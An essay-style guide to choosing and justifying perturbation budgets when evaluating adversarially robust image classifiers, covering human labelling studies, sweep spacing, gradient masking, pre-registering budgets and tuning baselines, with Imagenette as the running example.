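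Tramèr and colleagues tested this directly on MNIST by asking people to classify altered digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then moved the test digit towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

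| ℓ∞ budget | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, all the participants who saw the digit gave it the same label. So at MNIST's conventional budget of 0.3, a simple program could change what people saw in a fifth of the digits. Both estimates of the half-distance, 0.37 and 0.44, are above that budget and would have allowed it.

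One defence came with a proof that, at a budget of 0.4, it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but a budget of 0.4 is large enough to change which digit people see, so the original label was often wrong.

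Training for more robustness made this worse. On digits whose true label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. A defence's robust accuracy can therefore rise while its answers get worse, and an evaluator who looks only at robust accuracy won't notice.

With any norm, a budget will be too strict for some perturbations and too lenient for others. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 norm of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds almost invisible random noise. They also prove that building a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

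Small objects are especially exposed under ℓ2, because an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. For example, if a distant golf ball in Imagenette covers 20×20 pixels, it has 1,200 colour values, and changing each by 0.3 takes an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √1,200, or about 10. ImageNet's usual budget of 3.0 is well below that, but it would be enough to paint over a much smaller ball.

### What people see in natural images

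Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, sort perturbations by whether they change the label that a person, rather than a model, would give an image. They call this label the "oracle", and describe perturbations that change it as oracle-sensitive and those that don't as oracle-invariant. On CIFAR-10 they treat everything up to 8/255 as imperceptible and therefore oracle-invariant. At 16/255 they find that some images look unchanged and others partly resemble another class. At 32/255 many images have clearly changed class.

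Addepalli and colleagues think the largest budget at which the label still holds varies between images mainly because of contrast, meaning how much the light and dark parts of an image differ. Suppose a grey digit has a pixel value of 0.5 on a background of 0.4. An attacker who can change every value by 0.05, about 13/255, can darken the digit and lighten the background until both are 0.45 and the digit is gone. Erasing a white digit on black this way would take a budget of 0.5. Their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN show low-contrast images changing class at budgets that leave high-contrast ones recognisable.

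Addepalli and colleagues set a lower imperceptible limit for SVHN (4/255) than for CIFAR-10 (8/255) because many SVHN house numbers have low contrast, so perturbations become visible at smaller budgets. Their larger budget, at which some labels may change, is 12/255 on SVHN and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Half the distance between classes is also smaller on SVHN, at 12/255 compared with 27/255 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets the imperceptible limit is roughly a third of this half-distance, but two datasets are too few for a rule of thumb.

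These limits come from the researchers' own inspection of example images, as do others in the literature. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judge that perturbations of CIFAR images become visible beyond 16/255, which is twice Addepalli and colleagues' limit. They judge that the class becomes unrecognisable beyond 30/255, which is above CIFAR-10's half-distance.

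A small study with systematic labelling suggests that even 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

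If people would recognise every image that the classifier got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images scores 99.99% at the same budget. It may therefore be more robust than it should be, since a perfect score requires the original label even on images that no longer match it.

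The study has obvious weaknesses. All three participants belonged to the research team, and they also made mistakes on the unattacked versions of these images, so the attack didn't cause every error. Still, their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. RobustBench's maintainers chose their budgets assuming that the true label stays the same, but that seems to be false for several hundred CIFAR-10 images.

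The harm to the label also depends on which model the attacker targets. An undefended network reacts to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so attacking it tends to produce meaningless noise. A robust network ignores such patterns, so the attacker has to change features that people use too. Addepalli and colleagues use this difference to generate oracle-sensitive images, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite human experiments on ImageNet photographs with the same result. A budget that looks harmless in attacks on an ordinary classifier may therefore change labels when the target is a strong defence.

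### Imagenette at 8/255 and 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues also tested their defence on Imagenette, at 160×160 pixels. Their form of adversarial training teaches the network to keep its output stable under oracle-invariant perturbations but allows the output to shift somewhat under oracle-sensitive ones. The baseline, AWP, is a strong version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. Both use a small network, ResNet-18.

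| Attack | Budget | AWP baseline | Their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.73% | 82.98% |
| GAMA (gradient attack) | 8/255 | 57.52% | 59.51% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 57.40% | 59.31% |
| Square and RayS (no gradients) | 16/255 | 42.52% | 48.01% |
| GAMA (gradient attack) | 16/255 | 29.14% | 48.66% |
| AutoAttack | 16/255 | 28.86% | 31.78% |

Under AutoAttack, their defence leads by 1.9 points at 8/255 and 2.9 points at 16/255, before allowing for sampling error. At 16/255 the researchers give more weight to Square and RayS, which only query the model and don't use its gradients, because people still give the resulting images their original label. This is reasonable because some labels change at that budget, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A model may score higher under Square and RayS because the images are still valid or because these attacks search less well, and only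 people looking at the images could tell which.

The table's score of 48.66% for their defence under GAMA at 16/255 is hard to believe, because it is almost 17 points higher than the score under AutoAttack. At 8/255 the two attacks agree to within 0.2 points on the same model, and on the baseline they agree to within 0.3 points at both budgets. The GAMA score is also higher than the score under Square and RayS, which don't use gradients and should normally be weaker attacks. It could be a typing error, or GAMA may have failed on this model, which would be a warning sign of gradient masking. In either case, the AutoAttack score of 31.78% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, and later comparisons should use it.

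Addepalli and colleagues justify 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for SVHN by how the perturbed images look to people, but they give no separate reason for their Imagenette budgets. There is reason for caution about the larger one, because Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, but Imagenette includes neither. Its ten classes are also easier to tell apart, so its labels may still hold under larger perturbations, though this needs to be checked by looking at the images.

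### A labelling study for Imagenette

An evaluator can run a useful study in an afternoon or two. For example, they can take 100 validation photographs, ten from each class, and make five versions of each, one clean and four attacked at 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Twenty-five people from outside the project, in five groups of five, then label 100 images each. Every group sees every photograph once, and each group sees a different version of it, so nobody can recognise a noisy image from its clean copy. At five seconds per image, each person finishes in less than ten minutes.

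Several details affect the answer:

- **Target model.** The attack should target the most robust Imagenette classifier available, because attacks on an undefended one will make almost any budget look safe.
- **Attack.** Half of the attacked images could come from an attack that aims at a particular wrong class, which is more likely to produce a recognisable golf ball or church than one that accepts any error.
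- **Answers.** People choose among the ten classes or "can't tell", and say whether they are confident. Without the extra option, some will guess the right class from an image in which they see nothing.
- **Contrast.** Sorting the photographs by contrast will show whether the losses come from a few faint images, such as a white parachute against a pale sky.

The evaluator should set the rule for deciding when a label no longer holds before anyone sees the answers. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement on a new label, which leaves out images that people found confusing. Bartoldson and colleagues' rule also counts confusing images as invalid, which suits this purpose better because a classifier can't be right or wrong about a picture that shows nothing recognisable. With five people per image, the evaluator might treat the original label as holding if at least three people give it.

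Clean photographs will occasionally fail this test, so the relevant figure is how much more often attacked ones fail. The ceiling is the largest budget at which this difference stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5 percentage points. A hundred photographs give only a rough estimate, because even if none loses its label at 8/255, the true rate of label loss could still be about 3%.

Such a study can show that a budget is too large but can't prove that one is safe, because people see only the perturbations the attack found. On MNIST at 0.4, the program changed 37% of the labels, while a person with an image editor changed 88%. Editing a few Imagenette photographs by hand, within the budget, would be an easy extra check.

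### Whether the change has to be invisible

Many papers justify a small budget on the grounds that people can't see the change. Being invisible is a stricter condition than keeping the label. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, most people noticed changes of 4/255 to bird photographs, so a budget that kept changes invisible might have to be smaller than either of the usual ones for Imagenette.

Critics object that invisibility is the wrong criterion, because many real attackers have no reason to hide the perturbation. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may not care whether it looks grainy if no person checks it before it goes online. Addepalli and colleagues make this point to justify training at larger budgets, and Bouniot and colleagues argue that a model should still perform fairly well when the perturbation is visible but the class is recognisable.

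The objection is right about attackers, but raising the budget only partly answers it. An attacker who doesn't need to hide has no reason to stay within a norm, and could rotate the picture, crop it, cover part of it with a sticker or use a different photograph. Yang and colleagues, whose theory is entirely about distances in pixel space, acknowledge that perturbations limited by such distances "cover only a small portion of the space of possible attacks". Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 covers slightly more of that space.

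A better reply is to treat the budget as a test condition and make no claim about security. A laboratory can learn about steel by bending a bar until it breaks, without claiming that anyone will bend a bridge that way. Similarly, a fixed norm budget gives every defence the same precisely defined task, and the results show which training methods make a classifier's answers more stable. On this view, the change to the image can be visible, but the label must still hold, because otherwise the test would count wrong answers as correct.

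An evaluator who treats 8/255 as a test condition can't claim that a defence protects a deployed system without also testing the attacks that system would face. The evaluator also can't assume that a better score means better behaviour in general. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST models became more robust by the usual measure, but their labels for altered digits matched people's less often. This happened even with models trained at budgets below 0.1, far inside the range where the labels hold.

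## Choosing the range and spacing of a sweep

The budget at which the original labels stop being correct is an upper limit for ranking defences. An evaluator still has to decide where the sweep starts and which budgets to test in between. If the budgets are badly chosen, every model scores close to its clean accuracy or close to zero, and the results don't show which defences are better.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested whether defences that protect the privacy of training photographs also make face-recognition models easier to attack. At AutoAttack's default ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, every model scored within half a point of zero, "rendering comparisons uninformative". They repeated the attacks at smaller budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 (about 0.64/255, 0.13/255 and 0.003/255). At 0.0005, two defences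 applied to the same network scored 77.0% and 0.0%.

### The pilot run

A small pilot run can find the useful range before the main experiment. It needs an undefended model, which fails first and so shows where the sweep should start, and an adversarially trained one, which shows where it should end. For Imagenette, the evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Set aside 500 training images, 50 from each class, and train both models on the rest. The pilot images have to come from the training set because the validation images serve as the test set.
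2. Attack both models at 4/255 with a multi-step attack, such as PGD with 50 steps.
3. Keep halving the budget until the undefended model retains at least 90% of its clean accuracy.
4. Go back to 4/255 and keep doubling the budget until the adversarially trained model is close to zero.

With eight budgets, this takes 200,000 single-image attack steps per model, about as much compute as three epochs of adversarial training with seven-step PGD. Scores from 500 images can be off by about 4 percentage points either way, so they are accurate enough to locate the decline but not to rank defences.

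Undefended and defended models can fail at very different budgets. On Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs, an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 73.7% accuracy to 0.15% at 1/255, the smallest budget they tested. With standard adversarial training, the same architecture had only 34.6% clean accuracy but kept 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. Their sweep covered most of the adversarially trained model's decline, but it included no budgets small enough to show how the undefended model's accuracy fell.

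Published results suggest a rough range for Imagenette. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 11.1% at 2/255. Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline still had 28.86% accuracy at 16/255. A sweep that covers both declines must start well below 2/255 and end above 16/255. The two models differ in architecture, so these figures don't replace a pilot on the evaluator's own models.

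### Picking a budget by target success rate

A pilot can also supply a rule for choosing a single budget. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, proposed one because researchers had, as far as they knew, always chosen budgets arbitrarily for each dataset. They define the adversarial success rate as

η(ε) = 1 − robust accuracy(ε) / clean accuracy.

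This is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker can break within the budget. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, η is 0.25. The evaluator chooses a target for η and searches for the budget that produces it:

1. Train an ordinary model without any defence. Gerlach and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
2. Guess a budget and find out which test inputs an attacker could break within it.
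3. Compute η, and use it to make a better guess.
4. Repeat until η is close enough to the target.

They set the target at 0.10 and accepted values within 0.02 of it. The model has to be undefended because adversarial training requires a budget, which is what the search is meant to find. Every defence is then tested at the same budget.

Gerlach and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets of tables and measurements. They then trained new forests, this time tuning the settings for robustness as well as accuracy, and tested them at the chosen budgets. The last column is calculated from their median accuracies.

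| Dataset | Budget chosen for η = 0.10 | Clean accuracy, new forest | Robust accuracy, new forest | η, new forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% | 0.04 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% | 86% | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 92% | 83% | 0.10 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% | 0.01 |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% | 0.87 |

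The budgets differ by a factor of 400, so a value borrowed from one of these datasets could have been useless on another. But the attacker's success rate on the new forests was often far from the target. On the fraud data, the attacker broke 87% of the correctly classified inputs instead of 10%. The rule fits a budget to one trained model, and another model of the same type may respond very differently, so anyone who uses the rule should publish the baseline model with the budget.

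For the undefended ResNet-50 on Imagenette, η(2/255) = 1 − 0.111/0.998 = 0.89, so a sweep that starts at 2/255 misses almost the whole decline. If η rose linearly from zero, it would reach 0.10 at about 0.22/255. Most adversarially trained models would probably lose very little accuracy at this budget, so for photographs the rule is more useful for choosing where to start a sweep than for choosing a main budget.

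An evaluator could instead apply the rule to an adversarially trained baseline, with a higher target. For Addepalli and colleagues' baseline, η is 0.31 at 8/255 and 0.65 at 16/255, so a target of 0.5 gives roughly 12/255 or 13/255. The result would then depend on the baseline's training budget, which Gerlach and colleagues avoided, because a baseline trained at a larger budget will usually give a larger result. The evaluator would have to report the training budget next to the result.

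Gerlach and colleagues worked with decision trees, for which a solver can determine exactly whether a successful perturbation exists. For a neural network, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the measured η may be too low and the rule may pick too large a budget.

### Even steps, doubling and percentiles

The simplest way to space a sweep is in even steps. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* used six budgets, from 2/255 to 12/255 in steps of 2/255. The first step lowered the accuracy of its undefended ResNet-50 by 88.7 percentage points, and the other five together lowered it by another 8.7. Even steps work well over a narrow range, such as 4/255 to 12/255 for a group of adversarially trained models, but they are wasteful when some models fail at budgets many times smaller than others do.

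Doubling the budget at each step covers a wide range with few budgets. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale, for 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels. They trained a separate model at each budget, and did the same for four other kinds of attack, including ℓ2 and elastic distortions of the image. Their ℓ2 budgets run from 0.59 to 18.8 on pixels scaled to [0,1].

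They chose the smallest budget in each range so that an adversarially trained model would have about the same validation accuracy as an ordinary one. They chose the largest so that it would either reduce accuracy substantially even with adversarial training or change the images enough to confuse people. To show why the endpoints matter, they deliberately cut some ranges short, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they had in the full results.

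Doubling the budget at each step leaves wide gaps near the top of the sweep. Addepalli and colleagues' baseline loses 28.5 points between 8/255 and 16/255, and two defences could easily swap ranks in between. Adding 12/255 would fill the gap.

To place budgets where a particular model fails, the evaluator can run a minimum-norm attack on a baseline, sort the distances it finds, and test at percentiles such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. At the 50th percentile, the attack breaks half of the images by construction. Gerlach and colleagues' rule with a target of 0.10 amounts to choosing the 10th percentile among correctly classified inputs.

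Choosing budgets by percentile spreads them evenly over the decline in the baseline's accuracy, but only for that baseline and that attack. It also produces values such as 5.3/255, which nobody else will have tested. A doubling grid is better for publication because other people can reuse it. The percentiles are still useful for checking that the grid has no large gap where the baseline loses most of its accuracy.

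### A doubling grid for Imagenette

Doubling from 0.25/255 to 32/255 gives eight budgets, each with its own use:

| ℓ∞ budget | Use on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | shows where an undefended model starts to fail |
| 0.5/255 | traces the steep part of the undefended model's decline |
| 1/255 | tests the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold |
| 2/255 | allows comparison with work on distilled datasets |
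| 4/255 | matches ImageNet's convention |
| 8/255 | matches CIFAR-10's convention and most earlier Imagenette work |
| 16/255 | separates strong defences, if a labelling study shows that the labels still hold |
| 32/255 | checks the attack, since nearly every model should be close to zero |

The score at 32/255 shouldn't count towards a ranking, because many labels may no longer hold at that budget.

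If a model still scores well at 32/255, the evaluator can try 128/255, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class, which is about a tenth on Imagenette. A higher score proves that the attack has failed.

Small budgets matter most for weak defences and for pretrained models that receive only light adversarial training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which defends models that match images with text, describes 2/255 and 4/255 as "higher attack budgets". Its defended models averaged only about 20% accuracy over 14 datasets at 2/255, so a sweep that began at 4/255 would leave little accuracy to compare.

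A full sweep takes less compute than eight separate evaluations. A perturbation that succeeds at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so an image that fails at one budget fails at every larger one, and the evaluator can leave it out of those runs. In the pilot it is better to attack every image from scratch at each budget, because a score that rises with the budget is a sign of a faulty attack, and skipping images that have already failed would hide the rise.

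### Budgets below 1/255

Common image formats store each pixel value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change to a stored value is 1/255 of the range. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25/255 or 0.5/255, the only 8-bit image within the budget is the original. If an attacker saves the perturbed image, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step and turns a larger one into a full step, which exceeds the budget.

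Scores at these budgets therefore describe an attacker who can feed fractional pixel values directly into the network. However, evaluators usually shrink Imagenette's full-size photographs before classifying them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so whole-number changes to the original file can become fractional changes at the network's input. The evaluator would have to attack the full-size file to find out which fractional changes an attacker could produce this way.

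Rounding can also spoil an attack at slightly larger budgets. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding may make the classifier's answer correct again. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounded every perturbed image and counted only the attacks that still worked. When rounding spoiled an attack, they could repair it by searching through changes to one pixel value at a time. They found that rounding rarely mattered for a simple attack at a budget of 0.1, about 25/255, but did matter for their own attacks, which used much smaller perturbations.

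Later methods choose the direction of rounding more carefully. *DMS* (2024) uses the classifier's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, and *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of whole numbers as a separate optimisation problem. An evaluator making claims about image files should round before scoring and check that the rounded image is still within the budget. Fractional budgets are fine for comparing how quickly two models fail, as long as the evaluator reports that the inputs were not rounded.

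### Ballot scanners

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, had to choose budgets for a task with no benchmark. They attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Their hypothetical attacker controls the printing and wants bubbles that look empty to count as votes.

There were no agreed labelled datasets, so they made four, all of 40×50-pixel images. The first contains 42,679 greyscale images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. The second adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the borderline, and the other two are colour versions of these. They tested six types of model, from a linear classifier with about 2,000 parameters to image transformers with nearly 57 million.

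Their ℓ∞ budgets were 4/255, 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, each double the last, plus the maximum of 255/255. They give no rule for choosing these values. On a screen, they considered changes up to 8/255 imperceptible, began to notice them at 16/255 and found them easy to detect at 32/255. On printed ballots, they considered changes of 16/255 imperceptible too.

The next table shows robust accuracy for two networks trained on the greyscale set with borderline marks. The attack was a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. Mahmood and colleagues ran it once with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and once with a loss based on the difference between the network's two raw class scores.

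| Network | Attack's loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VGG-16's 45.3% at 255/255 can't be its true robust accuracy, because that budget allows the perturbations that made it misclassify every image at 64/255. An attacker could also replace a blank bubble with a filled one. The attack missed these changes because of numerical rounding.

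With cross-entropy, PGD's gradient is computed from the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. For one filled-in mark, ResNet-20 produced raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to handle properly. The predicted probabilities became exactly 1 and 0, matching the correct answer, so the whole gradient was zero and PGD had no direction to follow.

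The difference between the raw scores doesn't have this problem, because it keeps changing with the image even when the network is extremely confident. With this difference as the loss, ResNet-20's robust accuracy was zero at every budget tested. VGG-16's recovery at 255/255 probably has the same numerical cause. The attack takes larger steps when the budget is larger, and these may have moved the images to points where the gradient vanished.

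None of these networks had a defence, so gradient masking can appear even in undefended models. An undefended Imagenette classifier with 99.8% accuracy may be just as confident. If Mahmood and colleagues had tested ResNet-20 only at 8/255 with cross-entropy, they would have reported 30.4% accuracy under attack for a model with no robustness at that budget. Testing at a single budget can't reveal the rise from 16.8% at 4/255, which shows that something is wrong.

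The 49% scores at 16/255 are misleading for another reason. Half of the test images were blank bubbles and half were filled, and at that budget VGG-16 got every blank one wrong and almost every filled one right. The imagined attacker only needs the model to misread blank bubbles. A pilot on Imagenette should therefore also record accuracy for each class, in case a few classes fail at much smaller budgets than the rest.

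The part of the curve that matters also depends on the application. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that an attack succeeding on only 10% of blank ballot bubbles could reverse a race with a two-point margin if enough voters leave that race blank. In this case, the budget at which accuracy first drops below 100% matters more than the budget at which it reaches zero.

### Fixing the budget before seeing the results

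An evaluator who reports only the most flattering score from a sweep can mislead readers about how defences compare. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird results, one version of their own method had the highest score of six kinds of adversarial training at 1/255, with 43.97% against a rival's 43.95%. At 8/255 it came fifth, with 1.64% against the same rival's 5.60%. They published the results for all four budgets, but if they had published only those at 1/255, readers would have thought that the method was the most robust of the six.

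This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher who sees a disappointing result at 8/255 may sincerely decide that perturbations of that size are too visible, but would not have questioned the budget after a good result. Even if two defences are equally robust, sampling error can put each ahead at some budgets.

The evaluator should set the grid and the headline budget (the one used in the abstract and the main comparison) using only baselines and validation images. They should do this before attacking the new defence, and ideally before developing it, since people tune a defence by attacking it repeatedly. A dated file in a public code repository is enough to record these choices. It should state the norm, the grid, the headline budget, the baselines and the rule used to choose them.

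One workable rule is to choose the largest budget in the grid at which the perturbed images' labels are still correct and the adversarially trained baseline keeps between 40% and 80% of its clean accuracy. This leaves room for a new defence to do better or worse. Addepalli and colleagues' baseline keeps 69% of its clean accuracy at 8/255 and 35% at 16/255, so the rule gives 8/255, provided a labelling study finds that the labels are still correct at that budget. The limits of 40% and 80% are arbitrary, but nobody can choose them to favour a defence that hasn't been tested yet.

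Sometimes a budget fixed in advance turns out to be useless, as it did for Torp and colleagues. They kept the near-zero scores in their table, explained why they had added smaller budgets and reported all of them. That is the right way to change a plan, but the results still depend on which budgets are added. Torp and colleagues estimated that when a model's privacy leakage falls by one percentage point, it loses 0.31 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025, 5.4 at 0.0005 and 0.91 at 0.00001. Anyone who had picked just one of those budgets after seeing the results could have called the loss small or large.

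## Comparison models and test images

Suppose a new defence keeps 50% accuracy on Imagenette at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, that would be a respectable score for a small network such as ResNet-18. AWP, the best baseline of that size that Addepalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, scored 49.87% under AutoAttack. But AWP scored 57.40% on Imagenette, so the new defence would be worse than an existing method. Readers can only learn this from the comparison models in the new defence's own paper.

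### The minimum set

An evaluator needs at least three comparison models, with the same architecture, input size and training images as the defence:

- an undefended model, which shows how much accuracy the attack removes when nothing resists it
- a well-tuned adversarially trained model, which shows what the standard method achieves
- the defence with its key component removed, which shows whether the new idea is responsible for the result

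*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset that RobustBench doesn't cover. The defence, also called SORA, is a fast form of adversarial training that takes one attack step per image instead of several. The table gives results for one architecture under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.20% | 0.47% |
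| N-FGSM (earlier single-step training) | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD training, 2 steps | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD training, 10 steps | 77.62% | 50.70% |

Ten-step PGD training scores 15 points higher than SORA, but it has lower clean accuracy and takes much more compute. Teymourian and colleagues present SORA as a low-compute method and recommend multi-step training where compute matters less, so the full table supports their case. The first two rows alone would make SORA look like a breakthrough, and a paper that left out the last two while claiming the strongest defence would mislead its readers.

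A baseline can also fail without anyone noticing. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, scored 48.28% with the architecture in the table but only 18.64% with a plain ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's accuracy was also 18.64% on clean images and under every other attack, as happens when a network gives every image the same label. Because this TRADES run collapsed, SORA's 20-point lead on that architecture, at 38.94%, is not evidence that SORA is the better defence.

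Removing components from a defence shows which ones account for its gains. SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without its rule for choosing the size of the attack step. Removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy only to 45.35%, so that component hardly matters for robustness on this dataset.

The results can also show that a defence's main idea contributes less than another component. Addepalli and colleagues' main idea is to treat label-changing perturbations specially, but their defence also raises the training budget gradually. On CIFAR-10, removing the special treatment lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 0.9. Also fixing the training budget at 16/255 from the start lowered them by a further 5.5 and 2.9 points, so the gradual increase contributed more to both scores.

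### Tuning the baseline

A badly tuned baseline makes almost any defence look good. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty training methods using the same networks and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training scores 44.33% under AutoAttack, while PGD training with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's weights, scores 50.49%. The single-step method NuAT scores 50.10%, almost 6 points above the plain version but slightly below the one with weight averaging.

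Weight averaging doesn't always help this much. When Addepalli and colleagues added it to AWP on a larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy at 8/255 rose by less than 0.1 points. The evaluator has to try such additions on the baseline to find out how much they help.

Many papers instead copy settings. *AdaGAT* (2025) trained rival methods with the settings from their original papers and reported a lead of 1.36 points on CIFAR-10. A lead that small might have disappeared if the rivals had been better tuned. On a new dataset there may be no published settings to copy, and even a single setting can matter. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against attackers who prepare their perturbations on another model, while raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attackers who repeatedly query the model.

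Choosing the baseline by its rank on CIFAR-10 is risky. In Pan and Yao's comparison, NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. PGD training with weight averaging came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and second on Tiny ImageNet, which makes it a safer choice for Imagenette.

Teymourian and colleagues report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning their own method. An evaluator could make equal effort easier to check by following a fixed procedure:

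1. Give every method the same number of trial runs, for example eight, to search over learning rate, weight decay and training length.
2. Offer the baseline every general-purpose addition that the defence uses, such as extra data augmentation or weight averaging.
3. Choose the settings and the final checkpoint by accuracy under PGD on the 500 training images set aside for the pilot.
4. Train the chosen version three times with different random seeds.

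The repeated runs matter because some methods occasionally collapse. In Pan and Yao's comparison, ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so a single run could have made it look strong or useless.

On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues also tuned each baseline to a clean accuracy of around 80%. This stops a method from scoring higher on robustness just by giving up more clean accuracy.

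### Training budget and test budget

An adversarially trained baseline's score depends on how its training budget compares with the test budget. The CIFAR-10 results below, from Addepalli and colleagues (2022), are for one architecture trained with PGD at three budgets. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255 and GAMA at the larger budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
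| 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 30.84% | 15.77% |
| 10/255 | 79.38% | 48.68% | 32.40% | 18.18% |
| 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 36.95% | 26.73% |

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.4 points, but raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points. Someone who tests at only one of these budgets will think the model trained at the other is worse in every way.

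The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a new defence looks like an improvement. On the same architecture, Addepalli and colleagues' defence scores 22.73% when tested at 16/255, which is 7 points above PGD training at 8/255 and 4 points below PGD training at 16/255. Most users would probably still prefer it to the 16/255 baseline, because its clean accuracy is 15 points higher, at 80.24%.

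Training at the test budget doesn't always produce the strongest baseline. When tested at 16/255, TRADES scored 19.27% if trained at 8/255 but only 10.10% if trained at 16/255. The evaluator can't predict which training budget will work best, so has to train at several.

For Imagenette, training budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would fit the doubling grid. Each version of the baseline needs its own tuning, since the best settings at one budget may not suit another. The fairest single comparison is usually with the baseline whose clean accuracy is closest to the defence's. Comparing the defence with the best baseline at each test budget is stricter, because no single model achieves all of those scores. A defence that loses this comparison may still be useful. If the defence also has a training budget, the evaluator should vary it in the same way.

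### Using robust ImageNet models

Robust ImageNet classifiers already recognise Imagenette's ten classes, so an evaluator can test them without further training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) trained such models at five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and nine ℓ2 budgets, from 0.01 to 5. RobustBench's Model Zoo has more of these models.

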